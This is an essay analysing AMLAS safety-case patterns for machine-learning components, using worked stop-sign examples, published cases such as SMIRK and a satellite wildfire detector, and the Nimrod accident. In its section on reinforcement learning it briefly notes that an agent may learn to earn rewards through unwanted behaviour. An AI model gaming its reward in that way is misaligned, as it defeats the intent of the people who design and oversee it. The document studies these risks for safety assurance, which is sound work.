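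In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) argues that a better process would improve safety cases more than new notation or tools would. That seems right for AMLAS, because a black square is useful only if someone looks for problems in the data and acts on them.

### When the tests pass but the data argument fails

Suppose the team tests P1 on 1,000 frames that each contain a stop sign. The labellers overlooked 40 of the signs because they were badly faded. The detector missed the same 40 and 30 others. The test counts only the 960 labelled signs. The detector found 930 of these, or 96.9%, so it passes, but it should fail because it found only 93% of all 1,000 signs.

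A careful check of the labels would show that G3.6, the accuracy claim, is false, and the data argument would fail. But all five copies of G5.1 would still have passing results beneath them, so a reader who followed the arrows down from G2.2 would find nothing wrong.

The failure does not prove that G2.2 is false. In this example it is, but the team would not know that until it corrected the labels and ran the test again. The failure removes a reason for believing the test results, and how much that matters depends on which data has the fault:

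| Faulty data | Effect on the evidence | Effect on G2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development data [N] only | The verification tests are still valid | It keeps its main support, but there is less reason to trust the model in untested conditions |
| Internal test data [O] only | The team may have chosen the wrong candidate model, but the verification tests are still valid | It keeps its main support |
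| Verification data [P] | G5.9 is false in each copy that relies on the faulty images | It loses support for the affected requirements |
| The same gap in all three | The model never learned the missing condition, and no test covers it | It has no support for that condition, even if every test passes |

A fault in the verification data [P] can affect several copies of G5.1 at once, because they all draw on it. Five passing results are therefore not five independent reasons to believe G2.2. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a weakness, and in AMLAS the verification data is an obvious place to check.

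SCSC has no automatic rule for how far a failure should spread through an argument. Someone has to judge whether the goal above still holds, and SCSC suggests recording the reasons in the accompanying text. For the faded signs, the team should withdraw G5.9 and G5.5 for P1, along with G2.4 and G2.2, until it has new results. A few wrong labels in the training images, however, might not require any change to G2.2.

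The team also has several ways to respond. It can relabel the images and repeat the tests, which is probably the cheapest option, or add independent evidence, such as a trial on roads with faded signs. If neither is enough, it can make the car also rely on a map of stop signs, or limit the car to roads where someone regularly inspects the signs. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list the same four kinds of remedy: more evidence for the confidence argument, and changes to the safety argument, the design and how people operate the system.

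If G3.1 were an ordinary premise of G2.2, readers would be less likely to overlook a failure, but the diagram would be misleading in another way. Good training data does not make a car safe, and a model can pass sound tests despite some bad training data. A simpler improvement is to keep the side argument and add a note to G2.2 whenever part of that argument fails.

### Following one revised requirement

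Suppose a reviewer of G2.3 notices that R2 covers fog only down to a visibility of 200 metres, while the operating environment, [B], includes fog down to 100 metres. The team corrects R2 in [H], the ML safety requirements. The scoping argument doesn't change, because the component's own requirements are the same as before. All the others might:

| Argument | Work that the new R2 causes | Further work if the team retrains the model |
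| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | Update C2.1 and C2.5, and validate R2 again for G2.3 | None |
| Data | Extend the data requirements [L] and their justification [M], collect images in thicker fog, and validate the data again | None, unless the new model needs more images |
| Learning | Run new internal tests for G4.2 | Record the new model [V], the reasons for its design and its test results |
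| Verification of R2 | Run new tests, and revise any proof | Repeat both on the new model |
| Verification of P1, P2, R1 and R3 | None | Repeat all four |
| Deployment | Update the fog limit in the assumptions log [DD] and any tests that use it | Convert the new model for the car's computer and repeat the integration tests |

If the existing model passes, only one of the five verification arguments needs new results. If it fails and the team retrains it, all five do, because the old results are for a model that the car will not use. The new results may differ, since a model that learns to find signs in thick fog may also start to report signs that aren't there and fail P2.

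A change to a proof can force changes elsewhere in the safety case. In the fog model from the verification example, a sign 80 metres away keeps about 30% of its contrast when visibility is 200 metres, but only 9% when it is 100 metres. Perhaps no model could pass at 100 metres. If so, the team would have to ask the system engineers for another solution, such as a lower speed in fog. That would change the component's requirements, [E], and reopen the scoping argument too.

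When a team tightens a requirement, its old test results may no longer be good enough. When it relaxes one, the old results still support the requirement, but the team needs to recheck G2.3 because the weaker requirement may no longer protect the car. Relaxing a requirement after a failed test is tempting because it saves a lot of work.

### How old evidence survives

Hawkins and colleagues expect teams to repeat stages many times, and each repetition can leave old evidence in the safety case. AMLAS identifies an artefact by its letter, which does not change when the artefact does. Suppose the team revises R2, trains model 4 to replace model 3, and repeats only the fog tests. Context C2.2 now refers to model 4, but four of the five copies of G5.1 still cite results for model 3. The diagram looks complete because every box has a document in it.

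The AMLAS Tool could make this harder to notice, because its automatic updates may put the new wording of R2 directly above old results. Written justifications can go out of date in the same way, for example if J2.2 explains why a simulation was enough to validate the old fog limit.

Each document usually names the exact version of every document it depends on. SCSC points out that changing one document may then force changes to all the others, and sometimes another change to the first. It suggests keeping a separate index of the versions that belong together. For the detector, the index could list version 2 of the requirements, model 4, version 3 of the verification data and the five sets of results that go with them.

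Each set of results should also record the versions of the requirement, model and data used to produce it. Software could then flag every mismatch with the index, but someone would still have to decide what to do about each one. Results for the old model are of little use for the new one, but results for a requirement may still be fine if the team only corrected a spelling mistake in its wording.

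Evidence can also go out of date after release, when the car meets unexpected conditions. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (2024) proposes "operational claim points", which work much like assurance claim points and connect the design-time argument to a separate argument about operation. A team could put one on G6.4, the claim about managing violated assumptions, to link that claim to monitoring results as they arrive.

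### The boundary with the system's safety case

G1.1 is the top claim in the component's safety case and one of the claims in the car's safety case. The car's safety case might include a claim that the car obeys stop signs, supported by claims about the camera, the detector, the decision component and the brakes. It must also show that the requirements on these parts are enough together. The component's safety case doesn't include that reasoning and relies on assumption A1.1 instead.

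In the diagram, A1.1 is the assumption that the system safety process "has identified" the component's requirements, which would be true even if the requirements were wrong. Paterson and colleagues describe it in their text as the assumption that the process has identified them correctly, so a team should add "correctly" to the box.

York offers two ways to build the larger argument. SACE covers the whole autonomous system and produces the reasoning assumed in A1.1. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument is broader and combines SACE and AMLAS with an argument about the ethics of using the system, including who benefits and who bears the risks. Paterson and colleagues also mention ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, which could be used alongside AMLAS.

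Both safety cases can omit a requirement, such as one for response time. Hawkins and colleagues write that the system safety process must deal with any requirement that the ML safety requirements do not fully cover. They then refer to Stage 5 for the response time tests, although those tests are in Stage 6.

A component team could reasonably conclude from this that response time is the system engineers' job, and record that in J2.1. But the system engineers have allocated a response time to the detector. Because G1.1 covers all the allocated requirements, they conclude that the component team has dealt with it. Each safety case looks complete, but nobody has measured the delay. At 30 mph, a half-second delay means the car travels almost 7 metres further before it starts to brake.

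A gap can also open later, because the 80 metres in SR1 depends on the car's top speed. The UK Highway Code gives stopping distances of 73 metres from 60 mph and 96 metres from 70 mph, including a human driver's reaction time. If the manufacturer raises the top speed from 60 to 70 mph and nobody revises SR1, the detector could still satisfy every requirement in [E] and G1.1 would remain true, but the car might not be able to stop in time.

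SCSC's notation for connecting safety cases could help with both problems. A "contract" records which claim in one case supports which claim in another, and includes a justification that their contexts are consistent. SCSC warns that mismatches between contexts can be hard to find, and gives the example of a test computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the real one. For the detector, the contract could list each allocated requirement, including response time, with the claim that covers it and the team responsible.

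The team could also replace A1.1 with an "away goal", the GSN term for a reference to a claim in another module. Here, it would refer to the claim in the car's safety case that SR1 and SR2 are sufficient. That claim should state the top speed it depends on, so that an engineer who changes the speed can see that the detector's requirements need reviewing.

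## What published safety cases kept, changed and left open

Two published safety cases follow AMLAS closely enough to compare with the patterns claim by claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* covers the pedestrian braking system SMIRK and was written by a team that did not develop AMLAS. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023), from York and the space company Craft Prospect, argues for the safety of a model that looks for fires from orbit.

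When SMIRK's simulated radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLO model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second model then checks whether the object resembles the training data, and SMIRK brakes only if it does. Borg and colleagues call this second check the "safety cage". They limited the operating environment to a rural road on a clear day, with a top speed of 70 km/h, at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

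The wildfire system would use eight small satellites. A model on each satellite marks the pixels that show fire, and the satellite sends the ground a short text alert that is about 4,000 times smaller than an image. If the model misses a fire or gives the wrong location for one, the response may come too late. A false alert could send firefighters away from a real fire.

Both cases use version 1 of the patterns and keep most of its structure, but they differ in how they support the claims:

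| Claim in version 1 | SMIRK | Wildfire case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ML safety requirements are valid | Formal inspection by the partner organisations | The developers' written rationale |
| The data meets its requirements | Separate evidence for each of the four properties | One data evaluation |
| The development approach is sufficient | Claims about the model's type and parameters | The same, plus a claim about the learning process |
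| Verification is independent | A different company led the testing | A different organisation collected the images |
| The model meets its requirements | Tests only | Tests only |
| The test platform represents the real one | Cites the verification log, which does not discuss it | Not discussed |
| The component works when deployed | Claim reworded, with simulator results | Simulator results, but no deployment argument |
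| The component performs well in operation | Claim stated, with no evidence named | Left for future work |

### Requirements

SMIRK's one system safety requirement is to begin emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Instead of allocated requirements, its [E] lists two hazards: the component might miss a pedestrian, or it might cause "ghost braking" for something else.

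Borg and colleagues wrote one main ML safety requirement for each hazard. The model must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. Six performance requirements and four robustness requirements add detail.

In the Stage 2 pattern, G2.2 covers all the ML safety requirements and leads to the verification argument. SMIRK's G2.2 covers only missed pedestrians. Ghost braking has a separate claim, and the solution beneath it is the safety cage. This change weakens the argument, because a solution should refer to evidence and the safety cage is part of the design. The cage's presence shows that SMIRK has a mechanism against ghost braking, but not that the mechanism works.

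In 13 simulated scenarios, a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid was on a collision course with the car, and SMIRK never braked. The team could repair the argument by citing these results under the claim.

SMIRK has better evidence that its requirements are valid. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements document individually, met to compare their findings, and later checked the corrections. The inspection led to two new robustness requirements, one that SMIRK should identify pedestrians of any size and one that it should identify them whatever their appearance.

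The wildfire case relies on its developers' own reasons for each requirement, and one of those reasons is weak. The system should raise false alerts no more often than FIRMS, NASA's existing fire alert service. FIRMS reports about 5,000 fires a month in the United States, about 52 of them falsely, so Hawkins and colleagues set the limit at 52 false alerts a month. But they plan to use the system only in Oregon, which has less than 3% of the country's area. If FIRMS's false alerts were spread evenly across the country, Oregon would get one or two a month. The new system could therefore raise dozens of times as many false alerts there as FIRMS and still meet its requirement.

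The safety case openly treats the national figure as indicative of Oregon, so a reviewer can find the problem. The pattern calls for evidence that the requirements are valid, but a written rationale counts as that evidence even if its reasoning is wrong.

The translation also narrows another requirement. The system must identify 95% of all active wildfires the satellite captures, but the model only has to find 95% of those that meet a published set of detection conditions. The robustness requirement excludes fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. These limits may be sensible, since small, cool fires are hard to see from orbit, but the case should explain who is responsible for the fires the model may miss.

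A third requirement is that the emergency services hear about a fire within three hours of its start. This depends mainly on how often a satellite passes over and how quickly it can send a message, so the wildfire team rightly left the requirement with the wider system and recorded why.

### Data and training

SMIRK's simulator supplies the exact position of each pedestrian it draws, so the accuracy of the labels is easy to support. Claims about objects other than pedestrians are much harder to support, because the simulated scenes contain only what the developers added, and they added only five basic shapes. About 2% of the development images have no pedestrian, and only 0.23% contain a cylinder, the only one of the five shapes in that data set.

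Borg and colleagues found that the model needed those few images to distinguish pedestrians from basic shapes. They conclude that simulated data limits the validity of negative examples, and they leave open how to write requirements for them.

SMIRK's data requirements call for positive and negative examples without stating how many or how varied, so a few shapes are enough to meet them. The researchers mention that an animal could cause ghost braking, but no test includes one. Their description of the operating environment also rules out every object except a pedestrian, so the ghost-braking tests strictly fall outside it.

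The simulated radar is another weak point, because it gives every basic shape the same simple signature. The researchers acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results.

The learning argument relies on the model development log, [U]. In it, the developers describe how they divided the data, how long they trained the model and how they set the confidence threshold. They do not explain there why they replaced YOLO's default formula for choosing the best model, or why the new formula does not reward equal performance across groups of pedestrians. They later list this choice among their main lessons.

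In the wildfire case, the team used an existing data set whose labels nobody had corrected by hand. It noted that intense heat in towns might be wrongly labelled as fire, compared some of the labels with the images, and accepted a small level of error as normal for a large data set. During verification, the model raised many false detections in every urban image. Hawkins and colleagues do not link these detections to the labels, but wrong labels in towns are a plausible cause. If the data argument had required a separate claim that the remaining doubt about the labels was acceptable, the team might have checked the urban labels before training.

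The same team's internal test results look excellent, with 8 false negatives and no false positives in 1,000 small images. Both figures depend on how the team counted:

- **False positives.** The team counted one only if the overlap score for the non-fire pixels fell below 0.99. Each image has 48 × 48 pixels, or 2,304. In an image without a fire, the model could wrongly mark 23 pixels, an area of about two hectares, and still score just over 0.99. The requirement allows no such margin.
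- **False negatives.** The team reports that the model found 99.2% of the fires, but it divided the eight misses by all 1,000 images. An image without a fire can't contain a missed fire. If only 160 of the images had fires, the eight misses would be 5% of them, right at the limit.

The team also chose its thresholds by analysing the scores, so its justification for these results, J4.1, should explain why the thresholds are strict enough. Ideally, the team would have set them in advance.

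### Verification

SMIRK's claim of independence has good support. Semcon led the development of the model, and the Infotiv engineers who led the verification took no part in that work. Borg and colleagues also reserved some characters for the verification data, so the businesswoman, the child and the construction worker in those images did not appear in the data used to develop the model.

This made the test demanding enough to reveal a cost of the safety cage. For verification images within 80 metres, the results were:

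| | YOLO model alone | With the safety cage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The safety cage removes most of the false positives but makes misses about 14 times as common. Most of the additional misses involve the construction worker. With the safety cage on, SMIRK misses him in about 4% of his images, compared with about 0.1% for the businesswoman, presumably because he looks less like the characters in the training data. SMIRK also continues to ignore an object once the safety cage has rejected it, so one wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for him at all.

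One argument for accepting more misses is that, according to the hazard analysis, a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do almost nothing about ghost braking. Another is that the overall miss rate within 50 metres is about 3%, well below the limit of 7%. But the safety argument describes the safety cage only as a protection and contains no claim about the trade-off between the two hazards.

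The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. SMIRK's requirement allows the model to miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the researchers tested against a limit of 3%. The result was 2.3%, which fails the requirement, yet they conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

One of the two limits may be a typing error. The AMLAS pattern calls for a separate verification argument for each requirement, but SMIRK has a single argument for all of them. In a separate argument for this requirement, "99%" would have been in the goal directly above the test result, which could have made such an error easier to notice.

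The safety cage rejected every basic shape, so the remaining 23 false positives are images in which the model detected a pedestrian but drew a poor box. Braking would have been the right response in these cases, so the false positive count does not measure ghost braking. Borg and colleagues say their team took a long time to agree on terms such as "false positive", and they recommend internal training.

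In the wildfire case, the verification team collected images from five regions, one for each type of land in the requirements. The model failed on all the urban images, which came from Greater Tokyo. Hawkins and colleagues reasonably propose to record this in the safety case as a limitation of use. But the robustness requirement covers urban land, so the claim that the model meets it is false until the team removes urban land from the requirement. Oregon has cities too, so the team also needs a way to identify and discard alerts from built-up areas.

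The model failed on one image from outside the cities because it put the fire in the wrong position. The team was still investigating why it did so when it published the case.

The verification images also fit the requirement poorly. The requirement covers three sizes of fire: 30 to 60 metres across, 60 to 90 metres, and 90 metres or more. The fires the team selected were either less than 30 metres long, which is out of scope, or more than 100 metres, so the two smaller sizes were missing. A table comparing these images with the requirement, beneath the claim that the test data is sufficient (G5.9), would have shown the gap.

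### Two collisions

SMIRK's system tests include 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. The car hit the pedestrian in two of them:

| Scenario | Pedestrian's starting point | Car's initial speed | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TC-OS-5 | 20 metres away, running towards the car | 16.00 m/s | 15.99 m/s |
| TC-OS-9 | 15 metres away, walking diagonally towards the car | 11.00 m/s | 3.11 m/s |

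Both scenarios count as passes, because the test requires only that SMIRK begin emergency braking. Borg and colleagues report the collisions in their test results and note how close the pedestrians were. However, they don't mention the collisions in the safety argument in their appendix or in the log of erroneous behaviour.

The wording of the deployment argument makes this omission easy. In version 1, G6.1 is the claim that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements when deployed. SMIRK's G6.1 refers to the two ML safety requirements, which concern recognising pedestrians and rejecting unfamiliar input. A collision violates neither, so every claim about the tests can be true even though the car hit two people.

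This is partly fair, since the safety case covers only the recognition component, not the whole car. No detector can prevent every collision with someone who appears a short distance ahead. But the stated purpose of the system requirement is to reduce the car's speed when it cannot avoid a collision, and in TC-OS-5 the speed fell by only 0.01 m/s.

The short distance only partly explains that result. The pedestrian ran at 3 m/s, so the gap would have closed in just over a second. If the car had braked hard from the start, at 8 m/s², it would have hit the pedestrian at about 3.4 m/s. The car must therefore have lost almost all of the available time.

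The tests record no delay between the radar's first warning and the brake signal, so the recognition component was probably not at fault. The radar may have warned late, or the brakes may have responded slowly. Either fault would lie in the wider system, but the people responsible for that system need to know about it. The log of erroneous behaviour would be the natural place to report it, because the researchers intend other teams to use the log when designing the rest of the vehicle.

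SMIRK's argument about operation has a similar gap. Version 1 has one claim that the system monitors errors and another that it responds acceptably. SMIRK supports both with the safety cage, which responds by not braking and leaving control with the driver. This protects only against ghost braking. The log records that the model performs worse on partly hidden pedestrians, and SMIRK missed about a fifth of them in the verification data, but the argument includes no monitoring for such misses. The log also shows that the safety cage is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK turns it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

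The wildfire team had trouble deciding what counted as an error. It ran the model on hardware in simulated satellite passes over Oregon, but FIRMS had observed the area at a different time and so could not provide the correct answers. The team instead judged each detection by eye, from the colour of the pixels, and counted in three ways:

| Approach | Missed fires | False alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
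| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

Hawkins and colleagues deserve credit for publishing all three counts, because the differences show how much the result depends on judgement. They report that the critical count of 96 "marginally missed" the limit of 52 false alerts a month, although it is 85% over. A more basic problem is that they describe the counts as detections made "during the pass", while the limit is for a month. If the figures are for one pass, a second similar pass in the same month would bring even the moderate count to 54, above the limit.

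### Changing the patterns

Some teams have had to change AMLAS because their problem did not fit it. AMLAS expects fixed, labelled data sets, but a reinforcement learning agent produces much of its data as it trains. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace three artefacts in their adaptation, AMLAS-RL:

| Artefact | AMLAS | AMLAS-RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [N] | Development data | Training plan |
| [O] | Internal test data | Internal test plan |
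| [P] | Verification data | Verification plan |

They publish no redrawn patterns, but the change affects every box that cites one of these artefacts. G3.1, the claim that the data is sufficient, would have to become a claim about the plans. The same artefacts are context for claims in the requirements, learning and verification arguments, so those claims would need rewording too. A team can carry out a good plan badly, so the argument should also include a record of what the agent experienced in training.

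The four data properties remain but have new meanings. If the agent trains in a simulator, accuracy means the simulator reproduces real physics, and completeness means it covers the operating environment. Relevance means the agent receives the same kind of input in training as in the real system. Balance depends on whether the training plan makes the agent explore enough different situations.

Two other artefacts need different content. The development log has to include the reward function, because an agent may learn to earn rewards through unwanted behaviour. The log of erroneous behaviour has to record sequences of actions, since a single action may look harmless.

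In their wheeled-vehicle example, the model appeared to meet its requirements after 1,000 internal trials, and it went to a separate verification team. That team used random trials, trials that started close to an obstacle, and model checking, a method that calculates the probability of each outcome from a simplified mathematical model:

| Measure | Requirement | Random trials | Starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
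| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missions that reach the destination | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 in any mission | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | Presumably at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Only the trials near the obstacle revealed a failure, which supports AMLAS's advice to look for difficult cases. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to Stage 3 and discuss Stage 6 only as a later step for the team, with a better model.

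The passing results are weaker than they look. The limit on time in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the result compared with it is an average across missions. If half the missions spent 5 timesteps in unsafe zones and the other half spent 26, the average would be 15.5, even though half of them broke the limit. The success rate is also very close to the required minimum. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would reach 60.8% or more in about a fifth of such tests.

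The formal properties also contain an error. The researchers code a collision as 2 and a successful arrival as 3, but their printed properties require code 2 in at least 60% of missions and code 3 in no more than 10%. A vehicle that crashed in most missions and rarely arrived could satisfy them. The results suggest that the team checked the right properties and swapped the codes only in print. But in an AMLAS argument these properties would go into context C5.2, where a reviewer who did not look up the codes could easily accept them.

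A second extension, AMLAS-r, addresses changes in the operating environment. Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025) note in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* that frost or dimmer light can affect a component's performance and lead to accidents. They want developers to argue before deployment that performance will stay "reasonably unaffected" by such changes, and they find that AMLAS does not address this sufficiently. AMLAS-r adds a focus on reliability and a general definition of the term.

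AMLAS already has a claim about robustness, G2.5, but a model can meet a robustness requirement and still perform much worse in some conditions than in others. Suppose a detector must find 95% of stop signs in all conditions, and it finds 99% in daylight and 95% at dusk. It meets the requirement but misses five times as many signs at dusk as in daylight. A reliability argument would have to address that fall in performance, and it would fit most naturally beside G2.5.

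Paterson and colleagues separate safety from reliability because a safety claim depends on the system, its environment and its hazards. A detector could be reliably poor, for example by missing 10% of signs in all conditions. Hu and colleagues therefore want the reliability argument to accompany the safety argument rather than replace it.

### Whether the patterns improve safety

These cases show that teams, including some outside York, can apply the patterns to quite different components. They provide much less evidence that the patterns make a component safer. None compares a team that used AMLAS with one that did not, and none includes results from real use. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, the wildfire model had not reached a satellite, and the wheeled vehicle failed verification.

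York researchers also wrote two of the four publications, the wildfire case and AMLAS-RL. SMIRK is more independent, although its team invited the developers of AMLAS to give a workshop. Imrie and colleagues mention another outside case, from 2024, for a small self-driving vehicle called the QCar. It applied three of the six stages to an existing component, so AMLAS could not have influenced how the team first built it.

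Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, and Hawkins and colleagues count more than 1,000 downloads of the guidance. This uptake suggests that engineers find AMLAS useful, but it doesn't show whether the method prevents accidents.

Some details suggest that AMLAS helped. Inspecting SMIRK's requirements added two that the team had missed, independent verification showed that the wildfire model failed in cities, and the targeted trials revealed a weakness in the wheeled vehicle. A careful team might have done all of this without AMLAS, since inspections and independent tests are much older. The patterns may have made these steps harder to skip, but the published cases can't establish that.

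Completing the AMLAS patterns was not enough to remove errors from two of the published safety cases. SMIRK gives two different limits for the same requirement, and the wildfire case uses a national figure for one state. The SMIRK error remained after a formal inspection of the requirements, independent testing and academic peer review. This doesn't mean that AMLAS caused the errors or that another method would have found them.

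A controlled experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could plant faults in a component's data, requirements and test results, then ask several teams to decide whether the component is ready for use. All the teams would have the same documents and the same amount of time, but only some would have the AMLAS patterns. The researchers would compare how many faults each group found and how often each group approved an unsafe component.

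SMIRK would be a good subject for this, because Borg and colleagues have published its code, its 185 GB of data and its full safety case. It also already contains realistic faults, such as the mismatch between the 1% and 3% limits, so these would not need to be planted. Teams that had already read about those faults would have to be excluded.

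## How a completed template can still be a weak argument

A team can fill every slot in a template without examining whether the evidence supports the claims. The result can look the same as a sound argument, with no triangles, no hollow diamonds and a document behind every solution. The AMLAS Tool would show the same progress for both. The problem is much older than machine learning, and the best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Its safety case missed the fire risk that killed 14 people in 2006.

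### Four kinds of mechanical filling

The simplest weakness is citing a document without stating what it shows. Under G5.2, the claim that verification is independent of development, a team might write only "Verification log, version 3". The entry would be the same whether the log recorded that the developers never had access to the verification images or that they borrowed 200 of them to investigate a fault, which would be evidence against the claim. A solution in GSN only names the evidence, so the team should state the finding in a goal above it, such as "Only the verification team had access to the images until testing ended". A reviewer can then check that statement against the log.

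A team can also restate a claim as its own justification, and some AMLAS placeholders make this easy. In the 2025 patterns, the placeholder for J4.1 is "Justification that the internal test results indicate the model satisfies the ML safety requirements". Deleting the first two words leaves a complete sentence that gives no reason for the claim. The AMLAS Tool would count the box as finished after that edit.

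A completed template can also be weak because the pattern was used outside its intended scope. Suppose a carmaker replaces its stop-sign detector with a general-purpose AI model it rents from another company. The team can write the model's name in context C2.2, attach some test results and complete the diagram. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may update such a model outside the system owner's control. After an update, C2.2 would refer to a model the car no longer uses. The team would also lack access to most of the training data, so it might complete the data argument using only its own images.

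Applying AMLAS outside its main scope can be reasonable. Paterson and colleagues describe a team that applied it to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were difficult because intensive care is complex and the condition is uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatment scenarios were unsafe and how the model could contribute to them. AMLAS normally assumes that much of this analysis has already been done, so a team that only filled in the templates would have skipped it.

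The last kind of weakness is leaving out a hazard because the template has no slot for it. For example, someone could put stickers on a stop sign to make the detector mistake it for another sign. In version 1, Hawkins and colleagues include adversarial behaviour among the causes of bad input that a team must record in its erroneous behaviour log. The 2025 patterns no longer have that log, and none of the six conditions in the stop-sign example is specifically an attempt to fool the detector. A team could therefore complete every 2025 pattern without considering an attack. To find gaps like this, the team should start from each hazard and look for the claim that deals with it, because checking the template's boxes will not reveal a missing one.

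### Rewriting a weak justification

In J5.1, the team explains its choice of verification method. A weak version for R2, the requirement to find at least 95% of signs in fog, might be:

> Testing is an appropriate and widely used approach for verifying requirements of this type.

This is true, but it would fit almost any requirement on any component. A better version would be:

R2 sets a minimum detection rate, so the team tests the detector on one random frame from each of 124 signs, in fog with visibility down to 100 metres. The detector passes if it misses no more than two signs, which would support a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If it fails, the team will not extend the test. The signs come from six counties, but the team found no foggy images taken at night, so the system engineers have agreed to switch the detector off in fog after dark. The team did not use formal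 verification because the tools cannot analyse the full network.

A reviewer can object to this version because six counties may not represent the whole country, or because a newer verification tool may handle the network. The reviewer can also ask for the system engineers' written agreement. Writing the justification may help the team too, because they have to check what the images cover and so notice that none shows fog at night.

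A page of general praise for testing is as weak an argument as one sentence of it. If the text could go into another component's safety case unchanged, it contains no reasoning about this component. An argument that does give specific reasons can still be weak, because those reasons may be wrong.

### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing everyone on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

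According to Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The review also found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise.

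This assumption makes every slot easy to fill because the team thinks it already knows the answer. Developers of machine learning components can make the same mistake. In the stop-sign example, YOLO's past use in self-driving is a reason to consider it, but it does not show that this detector will find British stop signs in fog.

Past success is even less reassuring after a system has been modified. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that modifications to the Nimrod, including one for in-flight refuelling, introduced new risks that a suitable assessment would have identified. It also argues that the safety case did harm by giving a false sense of security and diverting resources from managing safety.

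People disagree about what the Nimrod accident shows. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the inquiry put much of the blame on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave's own conclusion was narrower. He thought a good safety case would have prevented the accident, and he recommended a new approach to safety cases, not their abolition. In a statement on the *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including that one.

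The Nimrod safety case is strong evidence that a safety case can be worthless as a safety tool. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it is one example and people examined it closely only after an accident.

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety arguments. They combined their findings with a survey of general fallacies to build a classification for people who write and review safety cases. Its categories include circular reasoning, such as restating a claim as its own support, and the omission of key evidence. Three arguments are too few to estimate how common such faults are, and a faulty argument does not prove that the system is unsafe. But the study shows that faulty reasoning also occurs in safety cases that did not end in disaster.

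### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases (see, for example, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, 2016). One of her main objections is confirmation bias. A team that has to argue that its system is safe will naturally look for evidence that supports that conclusion. She has also suggested that regulators can fall into the same bias when they should be trying to find fault. Hawkins notes that the problems Leveson identifies resemble those Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case.

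Hobbs (2015) is even more pessimistic, saying in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

The AMLAS patterns also make it easier to record successes than failures, because every goal is worded as a success. Suppose the detector fails its fog test twice, the team retrains it after each failure, and it passes the third time. The passing result goes under G5.5, but the pattern has no box for the two failures, although they make the pass weaker evidence. The team may have recorded them in a log, but a reviewer would have to know to look there.

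Defenders of safety cases have replied that the bias is not specific to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post on a system safety mailing list, asked why the assessors who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the same problem. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another post in the debate, reports that some companies present the same arguments about the same equipment to civil aviation assessors and under safety-case regimes, and that its writer sees no systematic bias in how assessors approach the work.

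This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that abandoning safety cases would remove the bias, but it is weak evidence that assessors are unbiased. If assessors in both systems tend to believe what companies tell them, comparing the two systems would not reveal that bias. It is also one practitioner's impression, and people are not good at noticing their own bias or that of colleagues they respect.

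Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms that rest on false premises, such as the idea that teams only write safety cases at the end of development. AMLAS, for example, runs alongside development. But they concede that the risk of confirmation bias is credible and deserves attention, even though Habli and Hawkins helped to write AMLAS.

### Whether safety arguments help reviewers

There is little evidence on whether reviewers make better decisions when they have a structured argument, though measuring this would be the obvious way to settle the dispute. Habli and colleagues point out that few other safety activities have been shown to be effective or good value for money either.

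*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found safety cases useful for communicating about safety. It also lists published criticisms, including a lack of guidance on building effective arguments and a poor ability to capture uncertainty. Nine interviews can show what practitioners value, but not whether safety cases help them catch more faults, and a clear diagram could even make a bad argument more persuasive.

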